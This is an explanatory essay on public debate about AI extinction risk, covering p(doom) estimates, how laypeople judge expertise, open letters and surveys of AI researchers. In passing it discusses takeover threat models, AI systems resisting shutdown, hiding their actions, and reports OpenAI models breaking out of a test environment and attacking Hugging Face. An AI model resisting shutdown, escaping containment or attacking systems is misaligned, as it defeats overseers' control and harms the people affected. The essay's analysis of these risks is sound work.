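# Expertise signals and polarisation in public debate about AI risk and timelines

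## What the debate over AI risk and timelines is about

The debate over AI risk is about whether artificial intelligence could become capable enough to wipe out humanity or take permanent control of its future, and what people should do about that risk. The debate over timelines is about when AI will become that capable. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a specified level of capability, and careful forecasters assign a probability to each date. AI researchers, company executives, philosophers, campaigners and politicians take part in both debates, as do many other people who post about them online.

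Existential risk means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish it from catastrophic risk, which they define as the risk of disasters that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow recovery. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Writers use both terms loosely. For example, in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts about an "AGI" that does science better than the best human scientists, which goes well beyond matching people.

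In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reduce the case for concern to two premises. The first is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and the second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity, which includes near-extinction and a total loss of human autonomy. The argument for the second premise is that a very capable system with its own goals would need resources that people also need, and people would plan to keep it under control, so there are grounds for conflict even if nobody built the system to be hostile. The AI would not have to be smarter than everyone, since millions of human-level systems running much of the economy and the weapons might be enough. A separate worry is that a person or group uses powerful AI to do the damage on purpose.

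Sceptics dispute both premises. Some expect AI to stall because intelligence may not be a single quantity that can keep rising, larger language models may never learn to plan, and developers may run out of human writing to train them on. Others accept that AI could become powerful but doubt that it would be hostile. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, told the BBC in 2023 that fear of an AI takeover was "a projection of human nature on machines", according to Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown*. The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to argue, similarly, that an AI could not want to kill anyone unless it had wants, and that it was not clear AI had any. The standard reply is instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced systems will tend towards the same sub-goals, such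 as staying switched on, because those help with almost any task, so a system could resist its operators without having human drives.

Some people also doubt that the problem deserves attention now. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) list many such objections: superintelligence is centuries away, the future is too uncertain to plan for, nobody can make a technology safe before it exists, engineers will learn what to fix from small early failures, and other problems are more urgent. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reject these objections and sort them by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", so the list is a critic's account of the skeptics' views. On timing, they reply that safety methods may take even longer to develop than the AI itself.

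In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) describes the dispute as layers of argument. The bottom layer consists of the arguments that occur to anyone first thinking about the subject, the next consists of the common rejoinders, and the one above that consists of the replies to those rejoinders. He admits that, until recently, his own case against worrying came mostly from the bottom layer. He still has no firm view, but he now thinks that people who dismiss the risk for such reasons need to answer the rejoinders.

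### Four questions that people run together

The question "Are you worried about AI?" combines several others: how capable AI will become, how soon, how dangerous it would be at that point, and what anyone should do. Answering one doesn't commit a person to any answer to the others, and a lot of confused argument comes from mistaking an answer to one for an answer to all.

The question of how capable AI will become has been partly answered. In late 2026, leading AI systems work with considerable autonomy, break into computer networks, speed up AI research and solve mathematical problems that had gone unsolved for generations. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the past year's gains in autonomy, hacking and AI research as "breathtaking". Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal this year, announced immediately afterwards that he was leaving mathematical research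 for AI safety, partly because he saw little future in the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. Many older arguments on both sides assumed much weaker systems, so a sceptical essay from 2021 that rests on what AI cannot do needs checking line by line. These advances do not settle how dangerous AI is. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems could not cause a loss of human control, and that to do so they would need to get much better at long-term planning, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown.

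When AGI will arrive is a separate question from how dangerous it will be, though people often treat a long timeline as reassurance. A commenter on the EA Forum's copy of the essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* described people who think that today's language models will never amount to AGI, but that real AGI, when it comes, will be hard to keep in line with human aims. Such a person would give a low chance of disaster by 2030 and a high one by 2100. Cappelen and colleagues work with a horizon of a few thousand years, so an objector who says AGI is fifty years away has not disputed either premise.

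What people should do about AI risk depends on how they expect humanity to survive it. The same three philosophers describe four ways this might happen: a scientific barrier stops progress, governments ban the research, the machines turn out to have goals compatible with ours, or people learn to detect and disable the machines that don't. Someone counting on a scientific barrier has little to do, while someone counting on a ban should be ready to use the first serious accident to win support for one. Those who hope for compatible goals have reason to cooperate with AI systems, and those who rely on detection have reason to monitor them very closely. So two people who agree completely about the danger can still want opposite policies. What people do also partly determines how dangerous AI turns out to be.

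### The published figures

Participants often reduce all this to one number, their p(doom), which is their stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. LeCun's is effectively zero, while Roman Yampolskiy, the computer scientist who co-wrote the catalogue of objections, puts his above 99%. It is hard to think of another technical question on which credentialed people disagree this much.

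Numbers like these would be more informative if they met the usual standards for a forecast. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) discusses the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studied how well experts predict events. Tetlock's solution to vague predictions was to tie each forecast to something measurable, set a deadline and wait for the result. That doesn't work well for a forecast of human extinction, because nobody would be left to check it. Tetlock now takes part in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chances of disasters of different sizes, starting with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. It includes smaller disasters because they can be observed and people may learn something from them about the larger ones. The table compares one of the project's estimates with figures given by prominent people.

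| Who | Figure | Outcome | Deadline reported | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | existential catastrophe | none | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none | Axios |
| Elon Musk, head of the AI company xAI | up to 20% | human extinction | none | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | human extinction | none | Axios |
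| Evan Hubinger, alignment science lead at Anthropic | above 10% | human extinction | within a decade | Axios |
| AI forecasters in the Outlook project | below 5% | about a billion deaths | 2050 | Harford |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | effectively zero | existential catastrophe | none | Field |

The figures in the column can't be used to rank people by pessimism, because they cover different outcomes and periods. Hubinger's "above 10%" is for the death of every human being within ten years, while Amodei's 25% is for any very bad outcome, with no end date. Hubinger may well be the more pessimistic of the two, but these figures aren't enough to settle it. The campaign group PauseAI, which wants AI development halted, prints a similar warning above its *List of p(doom) values* but still ranks the estimates, and includes Russian roulette and shark attacks in the ranking for scale.

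One person's estimate can more than double depending on which outcome counts as doom. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future in some way within the same ten years. Any of these could be reported as his "p(doom)". He added that his numbers changed from day to day and that readers should treat them as having half a significant figure.

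A little arithmetic explains a good part of the spread. Cappelen and colleagues treat their four routes to survival as layers of protection, and disaster requires all four to fail. If $f_i$ is the chance that layer $i$ fails, given that the ones before it have failed, then

$$p(\text{doom}) = f_1 \times f_2 \times f_3 \times f_4.$$

Someone who gives each of the four layers an even chance of failing puts the chance that all four fail at about 6%. Someone who thinks each is 90% likely to fail puts it at about 66%. Neither has to be certain of anything. A moderate difference in temperament, applied to four layers, makes their estimates differ about tenfold.

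The same final number can also hide opposite beliefs. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, split the figure into the probability $p_1$ that transformative AI arrives, the probability $p_2$ that it then takes over, and the probabilities $p_3$ and $p_4$ that the AI in charge has the wrong goals or, failing that, that people cannot correct it:

$$p(\text{doom}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \left[1 - (1-p_3)(1-p_4)\right].$$

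The term in square brackets is the probability that at least one of the last two failures happens. All four probabilities hold only for a stated time horizon. Suppose one person thinks transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving within that horizon and a 50% chance of ending in disaster if it does, while another puts the chance of arrival at 50% and the chance of disaster at 20%. Both report an overall risk of 10%, even though they disagree about both underlying probabilities. Evidence that AI was arriving sooner than expected would push their overall figures apart.

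Some people close to the debate want others to stop using p(doom). Hinton gives an estimate himself, but he told CNN that anyone estimating such probabilities is "just giving you their gut feeling". *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces a thread by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, who complains that people swap these figures at parties as marks of identity, much as they used to swap timelines. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Defenders of the figure claim only that it is a quick filter. They argue that answers of 0.1% and 90% reveal a disagreement however the terms are defined, and that people's views on policy often follow from it. That seems right for answers so far apart, but it doesn't help in comparing 10% with 25%.

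### Where people argue, and what each place rewards

Until 2023 the discussion took place mostly on specialist forums. The term p(doom) seems to go back to a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning and AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and within months Hinton had left Google and begun to warn the public. In May 2023 hundreds of experts and executives signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning, Hubinger backed him and gave the figure in the table. An argument that insiders had been having for years then became national news in the United States. By then Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was calling senators to a briefing on AI's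 dangers.

Hubinger posted the statement on X, formerly Twitter, where AI researchers talk to one another in public. According to Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat*, the people who make AI news often debate and explain it there, and occasionally break it, before other media catch up, though they are a tiny share of the site's users. X rewards speed and short, startling sentences. It offers little reward for changing one's mind, because admitting an error in front of an audience lowers a person's status. Debaters there write mostly for onlookers, who can change their minds without announcing it.

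Users of LessWrong and the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, write long posts and vote on them. Careful argument in the house style does well, and familiarity with the shared vocabulary helps a good deal. LessWrong also holds a yearly review to pick out posts that have lasted. Voters do not always favour alarm. In April 2026 EA Forum readers marked down a post titled *P(doom) ranges from 10% to 99% depending on who you ask*, and one comment suggested that its range left out everybody with a lower figure or none. Reddit users also vote on posts, but they divide into separate communities with their own moderators, so a post that does well in one may do badly in another.

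Podcast guests have hours to speak, so they can give the definitions that a post on X omits. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Fridman asks for the probability that superintelligent AI will destroy human civilisation, and Yampolskiy first responds, "What's the timeframe?" But Fridman's introduction had already given listeners the figure of 99.99% without a timeframe. Newsletters depend on returning subscribers, which favours prolific writers with a recognisable outlook. Two such writers, Zvi Mowshowitz and Scott Alexander, appear in PauseAI's list alongside the Turing Award winners.

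### Terms for describing the disagreement

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's conclusion, and a crux is shared if its answer would change the conclusions of both sides. For example, whether language models can become AGI is a crux for someone who would stop worrying if they learned that the models cannot. King (2024) lists two more in *Stop talking about p(doom)*: whether AGI would quickly become superintelligence, and whether superintelligence would be hard to align. King points out that people talk past each other when they don't specify which crux they mean.

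Polarisation has several meanings. In issue polarisation, opinions on a question move towards opposite ends, as when members of a group who used to estimate 20% or 30% now estimate 1% or 90%. In sorting, separate opinions become bundled, so that one of a person's views predicts the others. For example, the experts Field studied who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that people could always switch it off and that others were overstating the catastrophic risks. Affective polarisation is warmth towards one's own side minus warmth towards the other. It grows when a sceptic comes to despise "doomers", even if the sceptic's own estimate has not changed in a year.

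Deference means adopting another person's conclusion because of who holds it, without checking the reasons. A reader who starts saying "about 10%" because Hubinger does is deferring. When Gowers noticed that very intelligent people disagreed with him, he read their arguments instead of deferring.

An expertise signal is anything that leads an audience to treat a speaker as knowledgeable, such as a degree, a prize, a job at an AI company, technical vocabulary, a forecasting record or a signature on an expert statement. A percentage can also be an expertise signal. Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most non-technical people, including journalists, hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic and assume it is an expert estimate, although no established field has a record of predicting extinctions caused by AI.

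## How readers judge who is an expert on AI risk

Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award but disagree almost completely about the risk of human extinction from AI, and most readers can't check either man's reasoning. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* whether a layperson in this position can have good reason to trust one expert over another without becoming an expert too.

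Goldman defines an expert as someone who holds far more true beliefs about a field than most people do and can use them to answer new questions in it. A reputation for expertise is different from expertise, but it is all a layperson sees directly. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that laypeople can use to judge whether a reputation is deserved: the arguments experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge them (including degrees and other credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

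### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Expert arguments are full of statements that only specialists can assess, which Goldman calls esoteric. But if one expert rebuts every point and the other doesn't answer the rebuttals, a layperson can infer that the first probably knows the subject better, although quick, smooth replies may only show practice at debating. AI risk looks easier to follow than most technical subjects because so much of the argument is in plain English. Anyone can understand the claim that a system with a task has a reason to stop people from switching it off. But only specialists can assess whether today's training methods produce systems that pursue goals in that way, or whether a safety test would catch a system that hid its goals. So a reader can understand an entire debate and still be unable to tell who is right about the premises it depends on.

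Agreement among experts is worth less when they have copied one another, and Goldman uses probability theory to show how much less. Let $X$ and $Y$ stand for the facts that two experts each believe a hypothesis $H$. Their combined weight as evidence is

$$\frac{P(X \wedge Y \mid H)}{P(X \wedge Y \mid \neg H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}.$$

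The last fraction measures how much the second expert's opinion adds. If that expert would agree with the first just as readily whether $H$ was true or false, the fraction equals 1 and the second opinion adds nothing. Suppose a reader gives a 10% chance to some claim about AI, then learns that ten experts believe it, each of whom is twice as likely to believe it if it is true. If the ten reached their views independently, the reader's estimate should rise above 99%. If nine of them copied the tenth, it should rise only to 18%. People who work on AI safety read the same essays and move between the same few employers, and sceptics also borrow from each other, so the right estimate for either camp is probably much closer to the copying case. But copying is a matter of degree, and someone who hears an expert's reasons, tries hard to refute them and fails does add evidence.

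Goldman treats credentials as an indirect form of agreement, because examiners grant a degree when the candidate has mastered the methods and facts that they consider fundamental. The degree is therefore only as reliable as the examiners' knowledge. A doctorate in machine learning certifies that its holder can do machine learning research, but there are no established results about superintelligence on which to examine anyone.

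To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. With AI it is harder to tell which way financial interests bias a speaker. An executive who calls the company's product dangerous may be inviting costly regulation, advertising how powerful the product is, or hoping for rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Safety charities depend on donors who think the risk is serious, and academics with a rival approach to AI gain if the current one disappoints. Goldman worries most about a bias shared by a whole research community, because the colleagues who vouch for an expert then have it too.

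The philosopher Alvin Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Laypeople can't assess a prediction today that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there will be able to check it on the day. Someone whose predictions keep coming true must know something, and a layperson can find that out without learning astronomy. Nobody has a track record on human extinction, and survival so far doesn't refute a person who put the risk at 10%. People do have records on smaller questions, such as when AI would pass a particular test. Those records are useful, but they mostly concern what AI can do, and a person could be excellent at predicting that without being able to predict what very capable systems would do to us.

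Goldman calls his conclusion mixed. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later critique, is more pessimistic about whether trying to identify experts reliably takes a layperson from doubt to a better-justified judgement. For AI risk, this pessimism seems about right on the question of overall probability but too strong on narrower questions, where credentials and track records still give a reader some evidence of expertise.

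### Which field is the relevant one

Expertise on AI risk takes several forms, and a person can have any one of them without the others. Even a reader who could measure expertise perfectly would therefore have to decide which kind to measure. Machine learning experts can make neural networks work. Experts on the safety arguments know the case for concern, the usual objections and the replies to them, which many excellent engineers have never had reason to study. People inside a leading laboratory see systems that nobody outside has seen. For example, one of the OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked the company Hugging Face was an unreleased research system. Good forecasters know how often dramatic predictions come true, but may not be able to write code.

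The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field and add to it. People with interactional expertise can't do the work but can discuss it fluently with those who do. Collins is himself an example of the second kind. He explains in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* that he has spent more than three decades in conversation with the physicists he studies. Neither kind requires formal qualifications. Collins and Evans re-examine the case of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, whose land was contaminated by radioactive fallout from Chernobyl. The farmers knew things about their hills and flocks that the government's scientists needed and didn't ask about.

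A long-time writer on AI safety may likewise have interactional expertise in machine learning and contributory expertise in the safety arguments, with no degree in either. Outsiders can easily recognise fluency but struggle to judge how much expertise is behind it. To them, someone who learned the vocabulary of LessWrong in six months sounds much like someone who helped to invent it. Collins and Evans also distinguish expertise from political rights. Citizens are entitled to a say in how much risk a company may impose on them, even if they cannot estimate that risk.

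Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, examines experts who pass judgement outside their own field. He argues that an expert needs both enough relevant evidence and enough skill to interpret it, and success in one field provides neither for another. Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes, one for chemistry, and then campaigned for treating cancer with huge doses of vitamin C, a treatment that did not work. Trespassing is hardest to avoid on what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which require evidence or skills from several fields. His example is the question of what killed the dinosaurs, which involves palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography.

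Whether AI will cause human extinction is a highly hybridized question, meaning that answering it takes expertise from several fields. How capable the systems will become is partly a matter for machine learning and partly for economics. Whether they could defeat an organised human response depends on computer security, biology and military strategy, and whether governments would stop them in time depends on politics. Anyone who states a single overall probability, including the Turing Award winners, is therefore trespassing, or making judgements outside their own expertise, in several fields. Ballantyne advises trespassers to be less confident or to learn enough of the other field to judge the claim, as the philosopher Al Mele did when neuroscientists announced that free will was an illusion. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, are more lenient. They think trespassers often do have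 relevant skills and evidence, but that a justified trespasser must also know when to defer and to whom. By either standard, people who give extreme probabilities have the most to justify, since both 0% and 99% require confidence about every field involved.

Disputes over who belongs in the field are also disputes over authority. In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term boundary-work for the way scientists describe science to keep its prestige for themselves and deny it to rivals. He found that the description changes with the opponent. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall stressed that science was practical when he argued against the clergy, and that it was pure and theoretical when he compared it with engineering. In 2023 LeCun said that the people terrified of AGI were rarely the ones who build AI models, which makes building models the test of expertise. Concerned writers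 apply a different test when they dismiss a sceptical engineer for not having read the arguments. Both tests refer to a real competence, but each favours the side that uses it.

### When the verdict decides who is an expert

Readers draw their own line between experts and non-experts. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, tested whether people judge a scientist's expertise by the scientist's conclusion. They measured the values of about 1,500 American adults, in particular whether they favoured hierarchy or equality, and whether they put the individual or the community first. Participants imagined that a friend wanted advice on whether to trust a book about a disputed risk. They saw the author's photograph and a CV listing a doctorate from one leading university, a professorship at another and membership of the US National Academy of Sciences.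 They then read one of two extracts, assigned at random, in which the same author called the risk either high or low. The topics were climate change, nuclear waste and the carrying of concealed handguns.

Participants then said whether they considered the author a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert. When he called climate change an established danger, people with hierarchical and individualist values were more than 70 percentage points less likely to say yes than people with egalitarian and communitarian values. When he had the same CV but called the evidence unsettled, the egalitarian and communitarian group was more than 50 points less likely to say yes than the other group.

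Counting experts becomes unreliable if each side recognises only the scientists who agree with it, because each will then honestly report that most experts are on its side. Kahan and colleagues did find that people with different values disagreed about what most scientists believe. Still, thinking less of an expert because of their conclusion isn't always a mistake. A biologist is right to think less of a professor who argues that the earth is 6,000 years old, because the biologist has good independent grounds for rejecting that claim. Most people judging climate scientists or AI researchers don't have such grounds.

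The experiment didn't include AI. Its topics were ones on which Americans had already divided along political lines, and views about AI risk may not follow those lines nearly as closely. It also measured whom people count as an expert, not whether hearing about a consensus changes their minds. Readers who cite Hinton's prizes as a reason to worry about AI, or LeCun's as a reason not to, can still ask themselves whether the same prizes would have impressed them if the winner had taken the opposite view.

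### Hinton, LeCun and Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky is a useful third case because he has almost none of the credentials that Hinton and LeCun share. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California that has worked on AI risk since long before the subject was respectable.

| | Hinton | LeCun | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main argument | Digital systems may learn better than brains do | Machines have no drive to dominate, and language models are a dead end | Nobody knows how to give a superintelligence goals that people could live with |
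| Agreement | Yoshua Bengio and many others | A good number of machine learning researchers | Colleagues at MIRI; few others share his near-certainty |
| Credentials | Turing Award, Nobel Prize in Physics | Turing Award, professor at New York University | No degree |
| Interests | Left Google in 2023 to speak freely | Worked for Meta until late 2025, then founded a company with a rival approach to AI | Institute depends on concerned donors; sells a book on the subject |
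| Track record | Right about neural networks, wrong about radiologists | Right about neural networks, wrong about the limits of text | Early on the whole subject; poor early dates |

The case for deferring to Hinton is that he backed neural networks when they were unfashionable and was right. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, an essay about Hinton, LeCun and Bengio as they stood in 2023, points out that they took up neural networks when most of the field favoured symbolic AI, which works by explicit rules, and kept working on them through the lean years from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s. Hinton is also warning about technology he spent his career developing, and it is hard to see what he gains by doing so.

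However, Hinton no longer builds the leading systems. According to the same essay, the three pioneers had together produced one major paper in the previous five years, and had backed neural networks partly for a bad reason, their resemblance to the brain. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still train them. In a 2023 interview he explained that he became alarmed while working on a more brain-like way for networks to learn, when he realised that the standard method was going to be better. He is well qualified to make that judgement, but it only concerns how capable AI will become. To conclude that AI threatens extinction, he needs several further steps that fall outside his field.

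LeCun's credentials are nearly the same as Hinton's, so anyone who defers to Hinton because of his Turing Award has to explain why LeCun's doesn't count. LeCun was once a postdoctoral researcher in Hinton's group and later worked with Bengio at Bell Labs, but he publicly disagrees with both of them, so he is clearly not just repeating their views. In 2016 he said that machines would have to do most of their learning from unlabelled data, which is how developers now train language models. His predictions about what those models can't do have been much less accurate. Early in 2022 he said that no system trained only on text, however large, would learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Language models were answering questions like that within about a year. His new company also needs investors to believe that language models have limits.

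Readers who defer to Yudkowsky do so for his knowledge of the arguments. He has studied this question for over two decades, and he set out some of the reasoning years before Hinton and Bengio put it to the public. He also gave at least a 16% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, while Paul Christiano gave 8%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. By Goldman's arithmetic, this is mild evidence, favouring Yudkowsky over Christiano by a factor of two. But his early forecasts count against him. In the late 1990s he expected advanced nanotechnology by around 2010, and thought it quite possible that humanity would end with it. He also formed his basic views before modern AI existed, has never built a leading system, and is far more certain than most people who know the same arguments.

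It makes sense to rely on Hinton and LeCun for how neural networks learn, with more caution about LeCun's predictions of their limits, and on Yudkowsky for what the case for concern is. None of them has earned deference on how likely the risk is overall. The essay on the pioneers makes a similar point about a friend of its author, who was unconvinced about AI risk until Hinton spoke out in May 2023. The author thinks the friend's view shifted too far on Hinton's word alone, because nobody can forecast AI with the authority that physicists had about the atomic bomb.

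### Open letters as a count of experts

Open letters let readers see how many experts share a view instead of relying on one. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (May 2023) was explicitly meant to create common knowledge that a growing number of experts took the most severe risks seriously, so that everyone would know this and know that others knew it too. The organisers had to decide whom to call an AI scientist. They listed Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who run Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as "AI Scientists", but Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, under "Other Notable Figures". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) had the heading "Top AI Scientists Warn", though philosophers, legal scholars, economists and physicists had also signed. Their inclusion was arguably justified because the question spans several fields.

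Some people had dismissed extinction risk as an idea that no serious AI scientist held. The statement refuted that claim, since a handful of names was enough to do so. But it didn't record who read it and declined to sign, so a survey is needed to find out what share of AI scientists agreed.

*Pacing the Frontier*, the letter of 28 July 2026, was put directly to the people who build the systems. Its signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A copy of the list made that day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By 2 August the total was 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Dawn Song, who had signed the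 2023 statement as a Berkeley professor, signed the new letter as a vice president at Meta. The list makes it very hard to argue that none of the people building the models are worried.

Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the "strong consensus" among bitter rivals was a warning to heed. The rivalry matters because people at competing companies have less reason to copy each other, but "consensus" is too strong a word. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a rough calculation that divides the letter's signatures by the number of employees on LinkedIn. The result is 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind, or about 4% overall. The other 96% may have disagreed, feared for their jobs, or never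 seen the letter. Mowshowitz notes that a much larger share of the best-known researchers signed. That share matters more for judging expertise, but nobody has calculated it.

The signatures don't all carry the same weight. The list includes a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer, and 267 of the original signatories were anonymous, so readers know only where they work. Anthropic's chief executive signed and the company endorsed the letter, so its staff were hardly defying their employer by signing. One OpenAI employee, known on X as roon, says he signed under his real name and the organisers changed it to his pseudonym because it was "cooler". The pseudonym was probably the stronger signal of expertise to the audience they had in mind.

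The signatories also meant different things by signing. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" that people must slow down to survive. A colleague who posts as viemccoy signed but said they opposed stopping, and Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, said he didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary. The wording was broad enough for all three to sign. Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the letter, says it is ambiguous on purpose and that a blunter text would have attracted fewer names. Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at MIRI, objects that the phrase "emerging risks" lets the public think of hacking incidents while signatories think of extinction.

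Readers then infer more from the petition than it says. ABC7's headline, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), presented a request for the means to slow down later as a call to slow down now. In *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), Congressman Josh Gottheimer cited the warnings of "the people building them" in support of mandatory rules, which the signatories had not requested. Seventy of the original signatories added public comments, which are a better guide to what AI company staff believe than the total number of signatures.

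## What surveys of AI experts show and how they are used

Surveys of AI researchers should be a better guide to what the field believes than open letters, because they include researchers who would never sign one. But people on both sides of the argument about extinction cite these surveys, and mostly quote them correctly. Concerned writers point out that over a third of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Sceptics point out that only 3% of researchers named existential risk when asked what worried them most. These figures come from two large surveys with different questions and somewhat different respondents.

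### Asking for a probability

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its latest fully published results are from 2023. In October 2025 its methods *FAQ* still described the 2024 results as "coming soon". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 round. They wrote to everyone they could reach who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, about 20,000 people, and offered payment. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting people who were already worried. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers took part, or 15% of those contacted.

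Nearly all respondents answered two questions about very bad outcomes. For one, they had to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% probability among five possible effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad ("e.g. human extinction"). The median probability for extremely bad was 5% and the mean was 9%. About 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%, and 42% gave it less than 5%.

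AI Impacts randomly assigned three versions of the other question. The basic version asked how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The second covered only disasters resulting from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the third added the words "within the next 100 years".

| Version | Respondents | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
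|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Loss of control, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Any cause, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

These answers aren't quite consistent. A disaster caused by loss of control is one kind of disaster caused by AI, so it can't be more likely than all the kinds combined, yet its median was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader question. Most of that gap comes from rounding. People tend to answer 5% or 10% and rarely 7%, so the median doubled even though the share answering at least 10% was only slightly higher, at 51% compared with 47%. That share should still have been lower for the narrower question. It is safest to read the medians as "somewhere around 5% or 10%" and not to draw conclusions from the difference.

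In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The mean probability given to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, even though respondents expected machines to surpass people at every task 13 years sooner than respondents had in 2022.

### Asking for a worry

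In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) thought that asking researchers for predictions treats them as having privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. So they asked an open question instead, "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

The team emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post work before peer review. Of these, 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The paper's response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started, but the final analysis covers 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. The 2026 paper is a newer analysis of answers collected in June and July 2024, now more than two years old, which the team first reported on in *Visions, values, voices* (2025).

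| | AI Impacts | UCL |
|---|---|---|
| Date of answers | October 2023 | June–July 2024 |
| People invited | about 20,000 authors at six leading venues | 99,516 authors of papers on arXiv |
| Responses | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| Share of those invited | 15% | 4.3% |
| Payment | about $50 | none |
| Type of question | probability of an extinction-level outcome | the one thing that worries you most |
| Best-known result | median of 5% or 10% | 3.4% named existential risk |

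Of the 4,260 respondents, 3,718 answered the open question. The researchers sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three per answer. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). About 126 people (3.4%) mentioned existential risk. A separate category for alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will do what people want, accounted for 4.0%.

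The ranking depends partly on how finely the coders divided the answers. If existential risk and alignment had been one category, it would have held between 4.0% and 7.4% of answers, depending on how many were coded as both. At the top of that range it would have come fourth, just ahead of jobs. But not everyone who worries about alignment is thinking of extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues also point out that nearly 25% of answers mentioned some form of misuse or overuse. Under any grouping, existential risk was not the main worry of most researchers in 2024.

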